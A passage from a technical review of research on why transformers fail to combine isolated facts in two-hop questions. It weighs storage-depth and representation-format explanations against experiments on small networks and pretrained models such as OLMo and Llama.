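He and colleagues also tested a network that had already learned to use its OOD facts. They trained it further on 2,000 new facts about familiar entities, using relations that were new to those entities. For example, a new fact might name Michelle's favorite composer. The network saw the new facts only as atomic questions, along with 8,000 of the original ID facts and the two-hop questions that follow from those ID facts.

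When a new fact was the first hop, the network could often find the bridge entity and complete the second hop at once. When a new fact was the second hop, the network still found the bridge entity but failed to answer. He et al. conclude that using a new fact as the second hop takes either another long period of grokking or substantially more training data on the new facts and their combinations.

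The storage account does not explain this failure, because the network learned the new fact in the same layers that carry out the second hop. The format account explains it only if the match between an entity's two forms is incomplete. Michelle had already been a bridge many times, so her bridge state should have been well formed. But even in the looped network of Zhang and colleagues, the cosine between a bridge state and the matching embedding was 0.68, so less than half of the state's squared length lay along the embedding. When a network learns a new fact quickly from Michelle's token, it may rely on features of the token that her bridge state lacks. He and colleagues did not measure this in their network.

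In a separate experiment, He and colleagues varied which two-hop examples the original training set contained. When every OOD fact appeared as a first hop in some examples and a second hop in others, the network learned to answer OOD-OOD questions within 300,000 steps, and the right bridge entity could be read with the lens for every correct answer. When OOD facts appeared only as second hops, accuracy also rose, but correct answers were no longer accompanied by a readable bridge entity. They call this "fake" grokking, because the network seems to generalize without forming the circuit.

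That conclusion relies heavily on the lens. In a random graph, a network can't reliably answer a new OOD-OOD question without some information about the bridge entity, so these networks probably had that information in a form the lens could not detect, as happened in one of Ye et al.'s experiments. He et al. also have a second piece of evidence. When they gave these networks new facts, the networks memorized them but did not learn to combine them with old ones. Whatever path the networks had found was less general than the usual circuit, even though it produced similar scores on the original facts.

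### Why the results differ

Plain looped transformers, without slots or added embeddings, succeed in some of these studies and fail in others. The table compares the studies' settings.

| Study | Split | φ | Accuracy on OOD-OOD questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | By fact | 12.6 | Rises slowly |
| Zhang and colleagues | By fact | 7.2 | 54% to 84% |
| Kohli and colleagues | By fact | 7.2 | Rises after ID accuracy is nearly perfect |
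| Fu and colleagues | By entity | 2 | 8.3% |
| Zhang and Chen | By entity | 2 | At most 1.2% |
| Zhang and Chen | By entity | 4 | At most 7.2% |

The type of split offers a good explanation. When researchers split by fact, training on Michelle's many ID facts pushes the network to match her bridge state to her token, which also helps with her few OOD facts. When they split by entity, an OOD entity has no ID facts to provide this training. The network then has to handle a bridge entity that is new to it, and the experiments with embeddings show that it could do so if it received the entity in the right form.

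But φ changes along with the split, and it also affects how much the network gains by combining facts. In Fu and colleagues' data, memorizing everything means storing 20,000 items, twice the 10,000 atomic facts that a fully shared lookup would need. At φ = 7.2 on the single graph, it means storing 313,600 items, nearly eight times the 40,000 atomic facts. A low φ may therefore explain why Fu and colleagues' looped network answered only 71.1% of new ID questions.

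It is less clear that φ explains the OOD failure. When Zhang and Chen doubled φ to 4 and trained on answers alone, their looped transformer answered all new ID questions but still almost no OOD ones. This weakens the idea that the network failed because it had not learned to combine facts, but it doesn't rule out a threshold between 4 and 7.2.

The studies also differ in training time. Zhang and Chen and Fu and colleagues stopped after 3,000 epochs. The two-loop network of Kohli and colleagues needed about 7,000 to converge, and Zhang and colleagues trained theirs for the equivalent of almost 16,000. Since OOD accuracy tends to rise long after ID accuracy, the network that had mastered ID questions at φ = 4 might have learned OOD ones with more training.

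The share of isolated facts also differs, from 5% in the single graph to 50% in the pair of graphs. Ye and colleagues found that ordinary networks stopped using OOD facts even as first hops when the proportion of ID facts fell to half, though their experiment also reduced the amount of two-hop training.

The way researchers set up the networks adds further uncertainty. Kohli and colleagues started training with each loop leaving its input unchanged, so token embeddings at first reached the second loop intact. That may have made it easier to keep the two forms alike. Zhang and Chen used much narrower networks, and ID accuracy in the symbolic format fell from 78% to 13% when they changed how these networks encoded each token's position.

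Zhang and Chen saw plain looped transformers fail on the pair of graphs with both losses, so the training loss does not explain that failure. Wang and colleagues trained their models to predict only the final entity, as did Kohli and colleagues, so their successes do not show whether a looped transformer would learn to use isolated facts, or keep that ability, if it had to predict every token.

A fairly simple experiment could separate the effect of the split from that of φ. Each of the two graphs has 50,000 two-hop facts and 5,000 atomic facts, so 36,000 training examples would raise φ to 7.2 and still leave thousands of ID questions for testing. If a plain looped transformer then failed on the second graph even after very long training, the split by entity would be the likely cause.

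A second experiment would test whether the obstacle is where the facts are stored or the form in which the bridge entity reaches the upper layers. It would give a decoded bridge entity to a network with separate weights, leaving the training data unchanged. None of these studies tested that combination, and all the networks that received the bridge entity as an embedding also shared weights between loops. OOD second hops should still fail in this network if they fail in an ordinary transformer because the upper layers lack the facts, but they should work if the form of the bridge entity is the only obstacle.

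## Changing how facts are presented, with the network unchanged

If storing facts in separate layers made the failure unavoidable, changing the training examples should not fix it unless the OOD facts appeared in two-hop examples. Two groups have tried other changes on ordinary transformers. In *Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) added examples in which an entity is its own answer. Venuto and Venuto repeated each atomic fact one position later in the input, where the second hop takes place.

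### Examples in which an entity is its own answer

Atomic facts use Michelle in two ways. In "Barack, wife" she is the answer, so the network learns to produce a state that the output step decodes as "Michelle". In "Michelle, born in" she is the input, so the network learns what to do with her token. GPT-2 uses one embedding for both purposes, but the layers in between can transform it freely. Because neither example requires the state that produces "Michelle" to have anything in common with the state computed from her token, the two may share no features. The format account is based on this mismatch.

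An identity bridge is a training example whose only input is a bridge entity and whose answer is that same entity. For example, the input "Michelle" has the answer "Michelle". This forces the network to connect the two uses of her token without adding any new facts.

*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) explains the effect as a kind of analogy. When two things share one property, a network may transfer a second property from one to the other. "Barack, wife" and the identity example share the answer "Michelle", and the network also learns that Michelle goes with 1964. It may then transfer 1964 to Barack.

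Lin and colleagues used data with separate groups of head, bridge and tail entities. There is only one second relation, say "born in", and the number of first relations, C, sets the difficulty. With C = 3, the two-hop questions about Barack might cover the birth years of his wife, doctor and lawyer, which all differ. Each bridge entity belongs to only one head entity. The training set contains all the atomic facts and the identity examples but no two-hop examples.

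The networks failed completely without the identity examples. When these were included, a GPT-2-style network and a much simpler one-layer model both scored near 100% at C = 1, and their accuracy fell together as C rose to 9.

One simple explanation for the decline is that the network has learned a direct link from Barack to birth years and ignores the first relation. It could then only guess which of the C years the question is about, which would give an accuracy of 1/C, or 50% at C = 2 and 11% at C = 9. A third network, in the style of GPT-2 but with starting weights closer to zero, did better than 1/C, so it must have used the first relation as well.

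### Two theorems and a small example

Lin and colleagues proved their main results for the one-layer model, which they call Emb-MLP. Every token has a fixed row of logits, the scores that decide which answer the model gives. For a question X made up of tokens s1 to sT, the model adds up their rows and outputs the entity with the highest total:

f(X) = W[s1] + W[s2] + … + W[sT]

The table W is the product of an embedding matrix and an output matrix. The model amounts to one transformer layer whose attention weights all tokens equally.

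This illustrative table for two couples, with C = 1, fits all the training examples but is not the exact optimum.

| Input token | Michelle | Laura | 1964 | 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| George | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Michelle | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Laura | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| wife | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| born in | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Adding the rows gives the totals for each question about Barack and Michelle:

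| Question | Michelle | Laura | 1964 | 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack, wife | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Michelle | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Michelle, born in | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Barack, wife, born in | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |

In each of the three training examples, the right answer scores 1 higher than the next-best answer. In the two-hop question, which is not in the training set, 1964 scores 0.5 higher than the next-best answer.

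That result depends on the 0.5 in Barack's row, although no training example links Barack to 1964. Without identity examples, a simpler table would fit the training data. Barack's row could have a 1 for Michelle and zeros elsewhere, Michelle's row a 1 for 1964 and zeros elsewhere, and the rows for both relations only zeros. Every correct atomic answer would still score 1 higher than any alternative, but the answer to "Barack, wife, born in" would be "Michelle".

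Training puts the 0.5 there because it favors small weights. Since W is the product of two matrices, keeping both of them small keeps down its nuclear norm, written ‖W‖\* and defined as the sum of its singular values. This norm tends to be low when rows reuse the same patterns, and in the first table Barack's row is exactly half of Michelle's. Lin and colleagues therefore study the solution to this problem:

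minimize ½‖W‖\*² subject to q(X, y) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here q(X, y) is the margin, the logit of the right answer y minus the highest of the other logits.

Their formula for the nuclear norm shows how the identity example leads to the 0.5. Let y be how strongly Michelle's row favors Michelle over Laura, and x how strongly Barack's row favors 1964 over 1946. If the other entries follow the pattern of the first table, each extra couple adds this amount to the norm:

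√(4 + (y − x)²) while xy ≤ 1, and x + y beyond that

The identity example raises y to 2, because in Michelle's row the value for "Michelle" must exceed the value for "1964" by at least 1. At y = 2, the amount is 2.83 when x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2.5 when x = 0.5, so linking Barack to 1964 lowers the amount. Without identity examples, y can be 0, and the amount is then lowest at x = 0.

The two theorems state the general result for C = 1:

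- With identity examples, q((h, r1, r2), t) > 0 for every two-hop question.
- Without identity examples, q((h, r1, r2), t) < 0 for every two-hop question.

A positive margin means that the model gives the right answer. The theorems describe the solution to the minimization problem. Lin and colleagues found that the logits of trained models closely matched this solution, but they did not prove that training always reaches it. Their proof of the first theorem also requires sufficiently many entities. Their proof of the second compares the solution with a table that breaks one of the margin constraints. Adding the missing constraint repairs the argument, and the margin is still negative because the head entities then do not favor any tail entity over another.

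Xu and colleagues proved a similar pair of results for a one-block transformer that also learns where to attend. After the attention step has been trained with identity examples, the cosine similarity between the internal vectors for Barack and Michelle approaches 1 as the model gets wider. Without those examples, it approaches 0. In their experiments, GPT-2 reached a similarity of 0.96 and an accuracy of 99.7% with identity examples, compared with a similarity of 0.02 and an accuracy of 0% without them.

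The order of training also mattered for analogies in general. GPT-2 scored 100% when it learned that two entities were similar before learning that one of them had an extra property, but 0.7% when the order was reversed. If identity bridges work the same way, adding them after a network has learned its facts may be too late.

### A failure without layers

Emb-MLP has only one table, so it can't be failing because a fact is in the wrong layer. "Born in" and "Michelle" contribute the same logits wherever they appear. The standard GPT-2 network lost accuracy along with Emb-MLP as C increased, so Lin and colleagues conclude that the two work in much the same way. For their task, this is good evidence that a network can fail to combine facts for reasons unrelated to layered storage.

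It is much weaker evidence about the 2024 experiment. Emb-MLP only adds up rows, so it has no later step in which to use the result of one lookup in another. A supporter of the storage account would therefore expect it to fail too. When it succeeds, it uses a direct association between Barack and 1964 instead of a second hop, and Michelle's row plays no part in the totals for "Barack, wife, born in".

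The two-hop question that Xu and colleagues used leaves out the first relation and consists only of "Barack, born in". A network can pass this test only by linking Barack directly to the year, so passing can't show that it first identified his wife.

Lin and colleagues looked for the same kind of association in pretrained language models, which they fine-tuned on single facts from TwoHopFact, a dataset of real two-hop questions. They then gave the models prompts that left out the first relation. For example, a question about the city where a novel's author was born became "the novel was born in the city of". When a model answered the full question correctly, it usually also linked the novel strongly to the author's city of birth. Fine-tuning raised the probability of that city most clearly for questions that the model got right only after fine-tuning.

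Adding identity examples made no significant difference to accuracy in these models. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because pretraining had already taught the models the identity bridge, since ordinary text contains many repetitions. In support, they found that checkpoints of OLMo, an openly documented language model, were good at repeating the bridge entities from TwoHopFact. If they are right, being able to repeat an entity is not enough to make a model reliable at two-hop questions.

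Longer chains show another limit of direct associations. In a three-hop version of the task, Emb-MLP did not learn to link the first entity to the last when Lin and colleagues trained it on atomic facts and identity examples. It did learn the link when they trained it on atomic facts and two-hop examples, even without identity examples. The model seems able to extend an association by one step but not by two.

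*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) applies identity examples to a related problem, in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot answer questions that start from B. A pretrained model with about a billion weights reached 50% on these reversed questions. The paper attributes the remaining gap to a hard-to-remove shortcut that the model can learn instead.

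The accuracy of the network with small starting weights is harder to explain by a shortcut, because it exceeded 1/C. Lin and colleagues followed one such network through training at C = 2. It first learned to associate head and tail entities, while its accuracy on two-hop questions was still poor. Accuracy improved later, as the state produced by "Barack, wife" became more like the state produced by "Michelle". Stronger weight decay also brought these states closer together and raised accuracy. These results support the format account, since the network could use the second fact once the bridge entity had a suitable form.

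Even so, the task differs from the one that led to the storage account. In the 2024 experiment, the network already had a circuit for combining ID facts, and the question was why that circuit didn't work on OOD facts. The networks of Lin and colleagues had no two-hop examples from which to build such a circuit, and identity examples may have helped them start building one.

Venuto and Venuto tried identity examples on a harder task, again without any two-hop examples. Their graph had 200 entities and 20 relations, and any relation could come first or second. The network learned its training examples almost perfectly, but its accuracy on two-hop questions stayed at zero for both ID and OOD facts.

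They relate this to the decline that Lin and colleagues saw, noting that 20 first relations is well above the earlier maximum of 9. The real gap is larger, because Lin and colleagues define complexity as the number of different tail entities that can answer two-hop questions about one head entity. In the new graph, each entity starts 20 × 20 = 400 two-hop chains, which should lead to about 170 of the 200 entities. Associating a head entity with nearly everything else in the graph would be useless.

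The negative result is therefore good evidence that direct associations do not extend to a task like the original one. It is weaker evidence about how well identity examples can work under the most favorable training settings, because Venuto and Venuto used a weight decay of 0.03 and report no run with smaller starting weights. They also removed all the two-hop examples. A run that kept them would show whether identity examples can make OOD facts usable in a circuit that already works for ID facts. The storage account predicts that they can't, because training the model to answer "Michelle" with "Michelle" gives its upper layers no information about her birth year.

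### Moving a fact into the second-hop position

Venuto and Venuto had more success with a different change. In the usual training set, an atomic question and the second hop of a two-hop question occupy different positions. They added a second version of each atomic fact, with a placeholder token in front that moves everything one position to the right:

| Example | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer |
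|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary atomic fact | Michelle | born in | | 1964 |
| Atomic fact with placeholder | placeholder | Michelle | born in | 1964 |
| Two-hop question | Barack | wife | born in | 1964 |

In a two-hop question, the network represents Michelle at position 2 and produces her birth year at position 3. With the placeholder, her token is also at position 2 and the relation is at position 3. The placeholder carries no information, and the network does not have to predict it. No two-hop example contains an OOD fact.

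The network was an ordinary 8-layer transformer, the same size as in 2024. The graph was the small one from their test of identity examples. Every entity in it has one fact for each relation, which gives 4,000 atomic facts, 200 of them OOD. At φ = 12.6, the training set also contained about 47,900 two-hop examples.

Accuracy on OOD-OOD questions rose after a long delay and eventually became perfect, so the network had learned to use the isolated facts in either hop.

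An ordinary transformer can therefore use isolated facts as second hops without sharing weights between layers, so having separate weights in each layer is not an absolute barrier. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' argument that ordinary training does not push the upper layers to learn isolated facts.

Zhang and colleagues trained the upper half of a network directly on atomic facts, which repaired the second hop but damaged the first. The placeholder left the first hop intact, possibly because every fact still passes through the whole network in its usual format, so the lower layers have to keep retrieving it. But the two experiments used graphs of different sizes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

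### Why the ID facts need the new format too

Venuto and Venuto removed parts of the new training set, one at a time, to find out which ones mattered:

| Change to the training set | New ID-ID questions | OOD-OOD questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | success | success |
| Placeholder only for OOD facts | success | failure |
| Placeholder for all ID facts but only some OOD facts | success | partial success |
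| No two-hop examples | failure | failure |

The second row's result is the most informative because the network had seen Michelle's birth year at exactly the positions of the second hop but still couldn't use it in a two-hop question. If position were the only obstacle, the network should have been able to answer.

The exposure account also can't easily explain this result without a more precise definition of the second-hop role. OOD facts appeared in the same positions in the successful and failed runs. The runs differed only in whether ID facts also appeared in that format.

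Zhang and Chen provide some further evidence that position isn't the whole problem. They trained ordinary 8-layer networks with rotary position encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens rather than their absolute positions. "Michelle" comes directly before "born in" in the atomic question, as does the state that represents her in the two-hop question, so both lookups span the same distance. These networks still got no OOD questions right. But they got only 14% of new ID questions right in the format with one token per entity and relation, which suggests that they had hardly learned to combine facts. The experiment with the placeholder is a better test because its network had mastered ID questions.

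Venuto and Venuto suggest that ID facts connect the new format to the second hop. The network has learned from two-hop examples to look up Michelle's employer after identifying her as Barack's wife. It now also has to output her employer after the placeholder and her token. It can use one lookup for both if her token at position 2 leads to the same kind of state as "Barack, wife". Once the network shares the lookup, training on her birth year in the placeholder format trains that lookup too.

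This is plausible because each entity has only one OOD fact on average (200 OOD facts for 200 entities). If only OOD facts have a placeholder, converting Michelle's token into the form of a bridge entity helps the network with about one training example, which it could just as well learn separately. If ID facts have a placeholder too, the same conversion helps with about 20 facts about her, most of which the upper layers already hold for use in two-hop questions.

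Ye and colleagues found something similar at the first hop, where states produced by OOD facts came to resemble those produced by the more numerous ID facts. In both cases, the network seems to learn a shared form for an entity from the facts that take part in two-hop training, and the isolated facts benefit from that form, rather than from a general rule that the network applies to them.

In the third row of the table, every ID fact had appeared with a placeholder, but the network still could not use OOD facts that had appeared without one. Each isolated fact apparently needs its own training in the new format, as the storage account predicts. In the final row, the network was trained without two-hop examples and failed on ID questions as well, so the placeholder does not by itself teach it to combine facts.

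### The full-size graph

The complete recovery occurred on the small graph. Venuto and Venuto also trained on a graph of the original size for the same number of steps. There, the network learned both its training examples and the test questions more slowly, and OOD accuracy was still incomplete when training ended. They expect it would become complete with enough time, but they lacked the computing power to test this.

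That expectation is reasonable because the large graph has ten times as many atomic facts, so the same number of steps repeats each fact only about a tenth as often. The two graphs differ less in other ways. If φ is the same, an average entity is the bridge in about 240 two-hop examples in either graph, and an average relation is the second relation in about 2,400. In the 2024 experiment, graph size also made little difference to ID accuracy after a given number of passes through the data, but all of its graphs were larger than the small one here, and there was no OOD recovery to compare.

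When only some of the OOD facts had a placeholder, OOD accuracy did not recover at all on the large graph, whereas it had partly recovered on the small one. Venuto and Venuto say the large graph's lower density may be the cause, since each entity has only a tenth of the available relations, but that accuracy might also have improved later. The run with a placeholder only for OOD facts failed on both graphs, but the failure on the large one is hard to interpret because even the full method had not finished learning there.

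### Where the facts end up

The placeholder does not force the network to store facts in its upper layers. "Michelle" is still an ordinary input token, and it passes through all eight layers, so the lower layers could look up her birth year as usual and pass it on. The training method of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, bypassed the lower layers altogether.

The storage account would therefore need an extra step to explain the success. Most training at position 3 comes from two-hop examples, where the upper layers do the lookup. If the network comes to handle atomic facts at that position the same way, it has to learn the OOD facts in the upper layers too. The arrangement of the training data would then determine where the network stores a fact. The original failure would still come from missing copies, but the usual format of atomic facts would have contributed to it, along with the separate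 layers.

Under the format account, the upper layers might instead have held some trace of the OOD facts all along, but in a form that the bridge state could not reach. The new examples gave ID and OOD facts a common format, which would have made the stored form match the bridge state. The failure of the run with a placeholder only for OOD facts also fits this explanation. In that run, the upper layers may have stored Michelle's birth year but tied it to a representation of her that the first hop never produces.

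Venuto and Venuto did not measure which layers stored the facts before or after the change, so their result does not distinguish between these explanations. They designed the placeholder around the 2024 circuit but did not check at which layer the first hop finishes in their smaller network. If the first hop still takes about five layers, the correct answers imply that layers 6 to 8 can now supply the second fact. The answers don't show whether those layers previously lacked the fact or held it in an unusable form.

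The attention test that Zhang and colleagues applied to ordinary atomic questions could be repeated on placeholder questions. For "placeholder, Michelle, born in", the test would block "born in" from attending to "Michelle" in layers 6 to 8 only. If accuracy collapsed, the lookup would have moved to the upper layers, as the storage account requires. If accuracy held, the lookup would still be happening in the lower layers, and it would be unclear how the upper layers had learned the fact. Comparing the state at "Michelle" with the state at "wife", in runs with and without the ID placeholder facts, would show whether those facts made the two representations of the entity more similar.

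The method also depends on every atomic fact starting at position 1 in the original synthetic training set, so that moving it to position 2 trains the network on the fact at a new position. In ordinary text, a sentence about Michelle's birth can appear almost anywhere in a document, and a language model will usually have been trained on her name at many positions. If such a model still can't combine the fact with another, adding a placeholder in front of it is unlikely to help.

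## Moving facts between layers in pretrained language models

A pretrained language model has learned facts from ordinary text and can already combine some of them. Researchers can add a new fact to such a model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples. They can choose which layers may store the fact by freezing the weights of the others. If the storage account also applies to these models, a new fact should work as a first hop when the lower layers store it and as a second hop when the upper layers do.

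### Storing two new facts in the right order

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains of two facts, such as that Russ's wife is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. For 450 chains, the training set also contained the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with the middle step written out. The other 243 chains appeared only as separate facts. With 30 paraphrases of each question, the training set had 68,580 examples.

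They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps. But their accuracy on the 243 held-back questions stayed at chance, which the paper gives as 0%, when they had to answer directly. Llama and Qwen assigned the correct answers no higher probability than answers shuffled at random between questions.

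Balesni and colleagues point out that storing facts in the wrong order could hardly cause such a complete failure. If each fact were stored at a random depth, the first would be in an earlier layer than the second in about half of the chains, and the model should answer about half of the questions correctly. Extra copies of the facts in other layers would raise that share.

They tested the order anyway, using Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers:

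1. Train only layers 0 to 12 on the first-hop facts.
2. Train only layers 12 to 24 on the second-hop facts.
3. Train all layers on the two-hop questions.

The three stages were run twice to limit forgetting. The error on held-out questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance, so the model still could not combine the facts. Training in stages also made it worse at recalling single facts and at combining them in writing, though it could still do both.

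Storing facts in the right order is therefore not enough to make a model combine them. But the storage account only explains why a network with a working two-hop circuit can't use it on certain facts, and Llama may have had no circuit that could use these facts. The training data did little to favor forming one. There were 450 two-hop facts and 900 ID facts, so φ was only 0.5, compared with at least 3.6 in the 2024 experiment. Each birthplace was the second hop of only one training question, so storing a second copy of it would take as much capacity as memorizing that answer. The standard run also made only one pass through the paraphrases and used no weight decay. Balesni and colleagues mention the low ratio as a limitation, although they note that the ratio in ordinary pretraining text may also be low.

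The experiment also cannot show whether a circuit formed, because each chain yields only one two-hop question, leaving no new ID-ID questions to test the model on.

The format account offers another explanation. In the second stage, Llama learned Hay's birthplace from questions that contained her name, so layers 12 to 24 may have stored the fact in a way that only works when her name is in the input. Balesni and colleagues also suspect a mismatch in the form of the bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by training the upper layers of their small network with bridge states saved from two-hop questions.

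The first hop may also have failed to find Hay, in which case it would make no difference which layer stores her birthplace. In a separate experiment, Balesni and colleagues added a training signal that rewarded Llama for representing the bridge entity after layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training chains, but for the held-back chains the bridge entity could be decoded only at about chance level.

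### Combining a new fact with an old one

Llama did better when one of the two facts came from pretraining. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned it on sets of about 20 facts linking invented people to real things. One such fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. They then asked it about properties of those things, such as who created her favorite language. The fine-tuning data contained no two-hop questions.

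Across 17 such sets of facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions directly. If it succeeded only where it knew the second fact, its success rate on those questions was about 30%.

So the model can combine facts in a single pass. These questions resemble the OOD-ID questions of the small networks. The storage account predicts success here if pretraining has placed facts about Scala in the upper layers, and the format account predicts it if pretraining has taught the model to recognize Scala in many forms. To tell the two accounts apart, an experiment would have to use a new fact in the second hop and control which layers store it.

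### Freezing the lower or the upper layers

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, provide both. They taught OLMo-7B, another model with 32 layers, two sets of 20 facts about invented people:

- In the first set, a new fact such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" served as the first hop. The test question asked what language people speak in John Doe's city.
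- In the second set, a new fact such as "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" served as the second hop. The test question asked for the mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji temple.

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on the single facts, and in some runs they froze either the first 24 layers or the last eight. They scored each question by ranking the 20 possible answers by probability and counting how many came ahead of the right one. A score of 0 is perfect, and guessing gives about 9.5.

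| Frozen layers | New fact alone, set 1 | New fact as first hop | New fact alone, set 2 | New fact as second hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| All | 9.2 | 9.3 | 9.1 | 9.5 |

The model recalled the single facts perfectly whichever part of the network it had to store them in. But facts stored only in the last eight layers were of little use as first hops, and those stored only in the first 24 were of little use as second hops. The storage account predicts this pattern, which is the most direct evidence for that account in a large model. A general problem with the new facts would have affected both hops in the same way.

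The result also shows that training on isolated facts can put them in the upper layers. With no layers frozen, the new facts worked fairly well as second hops, although the model had never seen them in a two-hop example. Feng and colleagues confirmed this by fine-tuning all the layers and then resetting some to their original weights. With the last eight layers reset, the model could still recall who was mayor of Tokyo (0.1), but it could no longer use the fact as a second hop (6.3). Resetting the first 24 layers left the second hop almost unchanged, at 1.9.

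In the small networks, isolated facts did not become usable in this way. One possible reason for the difference is that OLMo made only eight passes through the new facts. Brief training may leave copies of a fact at several depths, whereas thousands of passes with weight decay could remove any copies not needed to fit the training examples. OLMo had also learned from pretraining how to combine facts about Tokyo.

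Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, provide further evidence that fine-tuning stores a fact at more than one depth. They fine-tuned four language models on facts about which actors appeared together in invented films, then ran the original models with the fine-tuned weights switched in at selected token positions. Using the fine-tuned weights at only the first actor's name and the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the new knowledge, and in some cases one of the two positions was enough. At the last token, the lookup relied on feed-forward steps in the final layers, so those layers could retrieve a new fact even when the original weights had processed the actor's name. A second hop needs a lookup of this kind, but these tests involved only single facts.

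The freezing experiment also suggests that Balesni and colleagues may have placed Llama's second-hop facts too low in the network. They put these facts in layers 12 to 24 and kept the last eight layers frozen during that stage. In OLMo, freezing the last eight layers stopped new facts from working as second hops, though Llama may be organized differently.

The evidence from OLMo is also limited, because it comes from 20 facts per set and ranking the correct answer highly among 20 options is easier than producing it in free text. The results depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B could also use new facts in two-hop questions, but they did worse when the new fact was the second hop.

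### Moving the second hop to another model

In another experiment, Feng and colleagues took the ability to perform a second hop from one copy of the model and transferred it to another. They invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", and assigned an animal to each city. If John Doe dax Tokyo and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe wug the tiger. The training data never directly stated that Tokyo's animal is the tiger.

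They first trained the model on the "dax" facts (F), then on the "wug" statements that follow from them (I), and recorded how the second step had changed the weights. They added this change to another copy of the model, which had learned a different set of "dax" facts (F′):

new weights = W(F′) + W(F, then I) − W(F)

The second model did well on the statements that followed from its own facts. The average rank of the right answer improved from 9.1 to 1.1, compared with 8.4 in a control that used the weight change from training on the "wug" statements alone. A change that contained only memorized answers would have carried over the old "wug" statements instead. Some memorized answers did carry over, since the old statements reached a rank of 3.3.

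The weight change therefore contained a second hop from cities to animals that worked even with first-hop facts that were not in its training data. The model had learned this hop from two-hop answers, as the small networks of Ye and colleagues did. Because the transfer involved the whole network, it doesn't show which layers performed the second hop.

### Editing facts in early or deep layers

Knowledge editing aims to change one fact in a model without retraining it on everything else. One such method, AlphaEdit, writes the new fact into early feed-forward layers. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested whether models can use these edits in two-hop questions about real people and things. The table shows accuracy according to which of the two facts AlphaEdit had changed.

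| Edited fact | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop only | 58% | 30% | 39% |
| Second hop only | 9% | 6% | 12% |

The storage account predicts this difference, but the format account may also explain it. AlphaEdit ties each edit to the name of its subject. When the edited fact is the second hop, its subject is the bridge entity, whose name doesn't appear in the question. The edit may therefore fail because the bridge entity reaches it in the wrong form.

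Ordinary fine-tuning, which changes every layer, gave accuracies of 81% to 89% on questions whose answer was the newly taught object. This seems to support the storage account, but the model may have been repeating the new object too readily, which would also produce correct answers on these questions. Shi trained a separate copy of the model for each case, going over the new fact and its paraphrases 40 times. Afterwards, the model correctly answered only 26% to 42% of the questions about other subjects of the same relation that it had answered correctly before.

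IFMET, an editing method from 2025, is closer to the fix implied by the storage account. According to Shi, it also edits deeper feed-forward layers, using multi-hop prompts. This puts a copy of the new fact where a second hop might require it. However, the prompts could also train the model to retrieve the fact from a bridge state, so an improvement would not show that depth alone was responsible.

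### Bridge entities that arrive too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues (2024) studied how pretrained models answer two-hop questions. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that they found a division between early and later layers similar to the one in the small networks, and traced many failures to a first hop that finished too late.

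Their remedy, back-patching, copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and lets the network continue from there. If layer 20 has just identified Michelle, her representation can pass through layers 10 to 20 again. This corrected some of the models' wrong answers. The storage account explains why, since the network can then use facts stored in layers it has already passed. But back-patching also gives the network more steps of computation, which might help for other reasons.

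Shi narrowed down how early in the layers the model must represent the bridge entity. Shi took questions that describe the entity, such as "the country of citizenship of" a person, and replaced the hidden state at the end of the description with the one the model produces when it reads the entity's name in a neutral sentence. In Llama 3 8B, replacing the state in one of the first ten or so layers raised accuracy from 3% to as much as 26%, compared with 33% when the question named the entity. Replacing it in late layers did not help.

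A new fact can fail in the first hop for the same reason. Shi taught models changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship of Japan, and then asked for the head of state of that person's country. The models had learned who leads Japan in pretraining. Before the change, they answered 51% to 54% of such questions correctly using their original facts. After ordinary fine-tuning, they could nearly always state the new fact but answered only 30% of the questions correctly.

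In Qwen2.5-7B, the bridge state at layer 24 of 28 was still closer to the old country than to the new one in 62% of cases. When Shi replaced the bridge state in a middle layer with the model's own state for the new country, accuracy rose from 21–28% to about 55%. The weights stayed the same, so the model must already have had a usable copy of the second fact.

Shi concludes that fine-tuning teaches a model to output a new fact without representing it in a form that the next hop can use. This is a version of the format account, but Shi's repair is less specific than the one Fu and colleagues made in a looped network. Fu and colleagues used the network's own top prediction, whereas Shi supplied the correct entity from outside, which would also help if the first hop had failed to find it.

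Storage depth may also be part of the problem. AlphaEdit, which writes facts into early layers, scored 46% to 53% on these questions, compared with 30% for ordinary fine-tuning. If the storage account is right, a fact stored in early layers should work better as the first hop. But Shi found that AlphaEdit also brought the bridge state closer to the new entity, so it is hard to separate the effect of where the model stores the first fact from the effect of the form the bridge entity takes.

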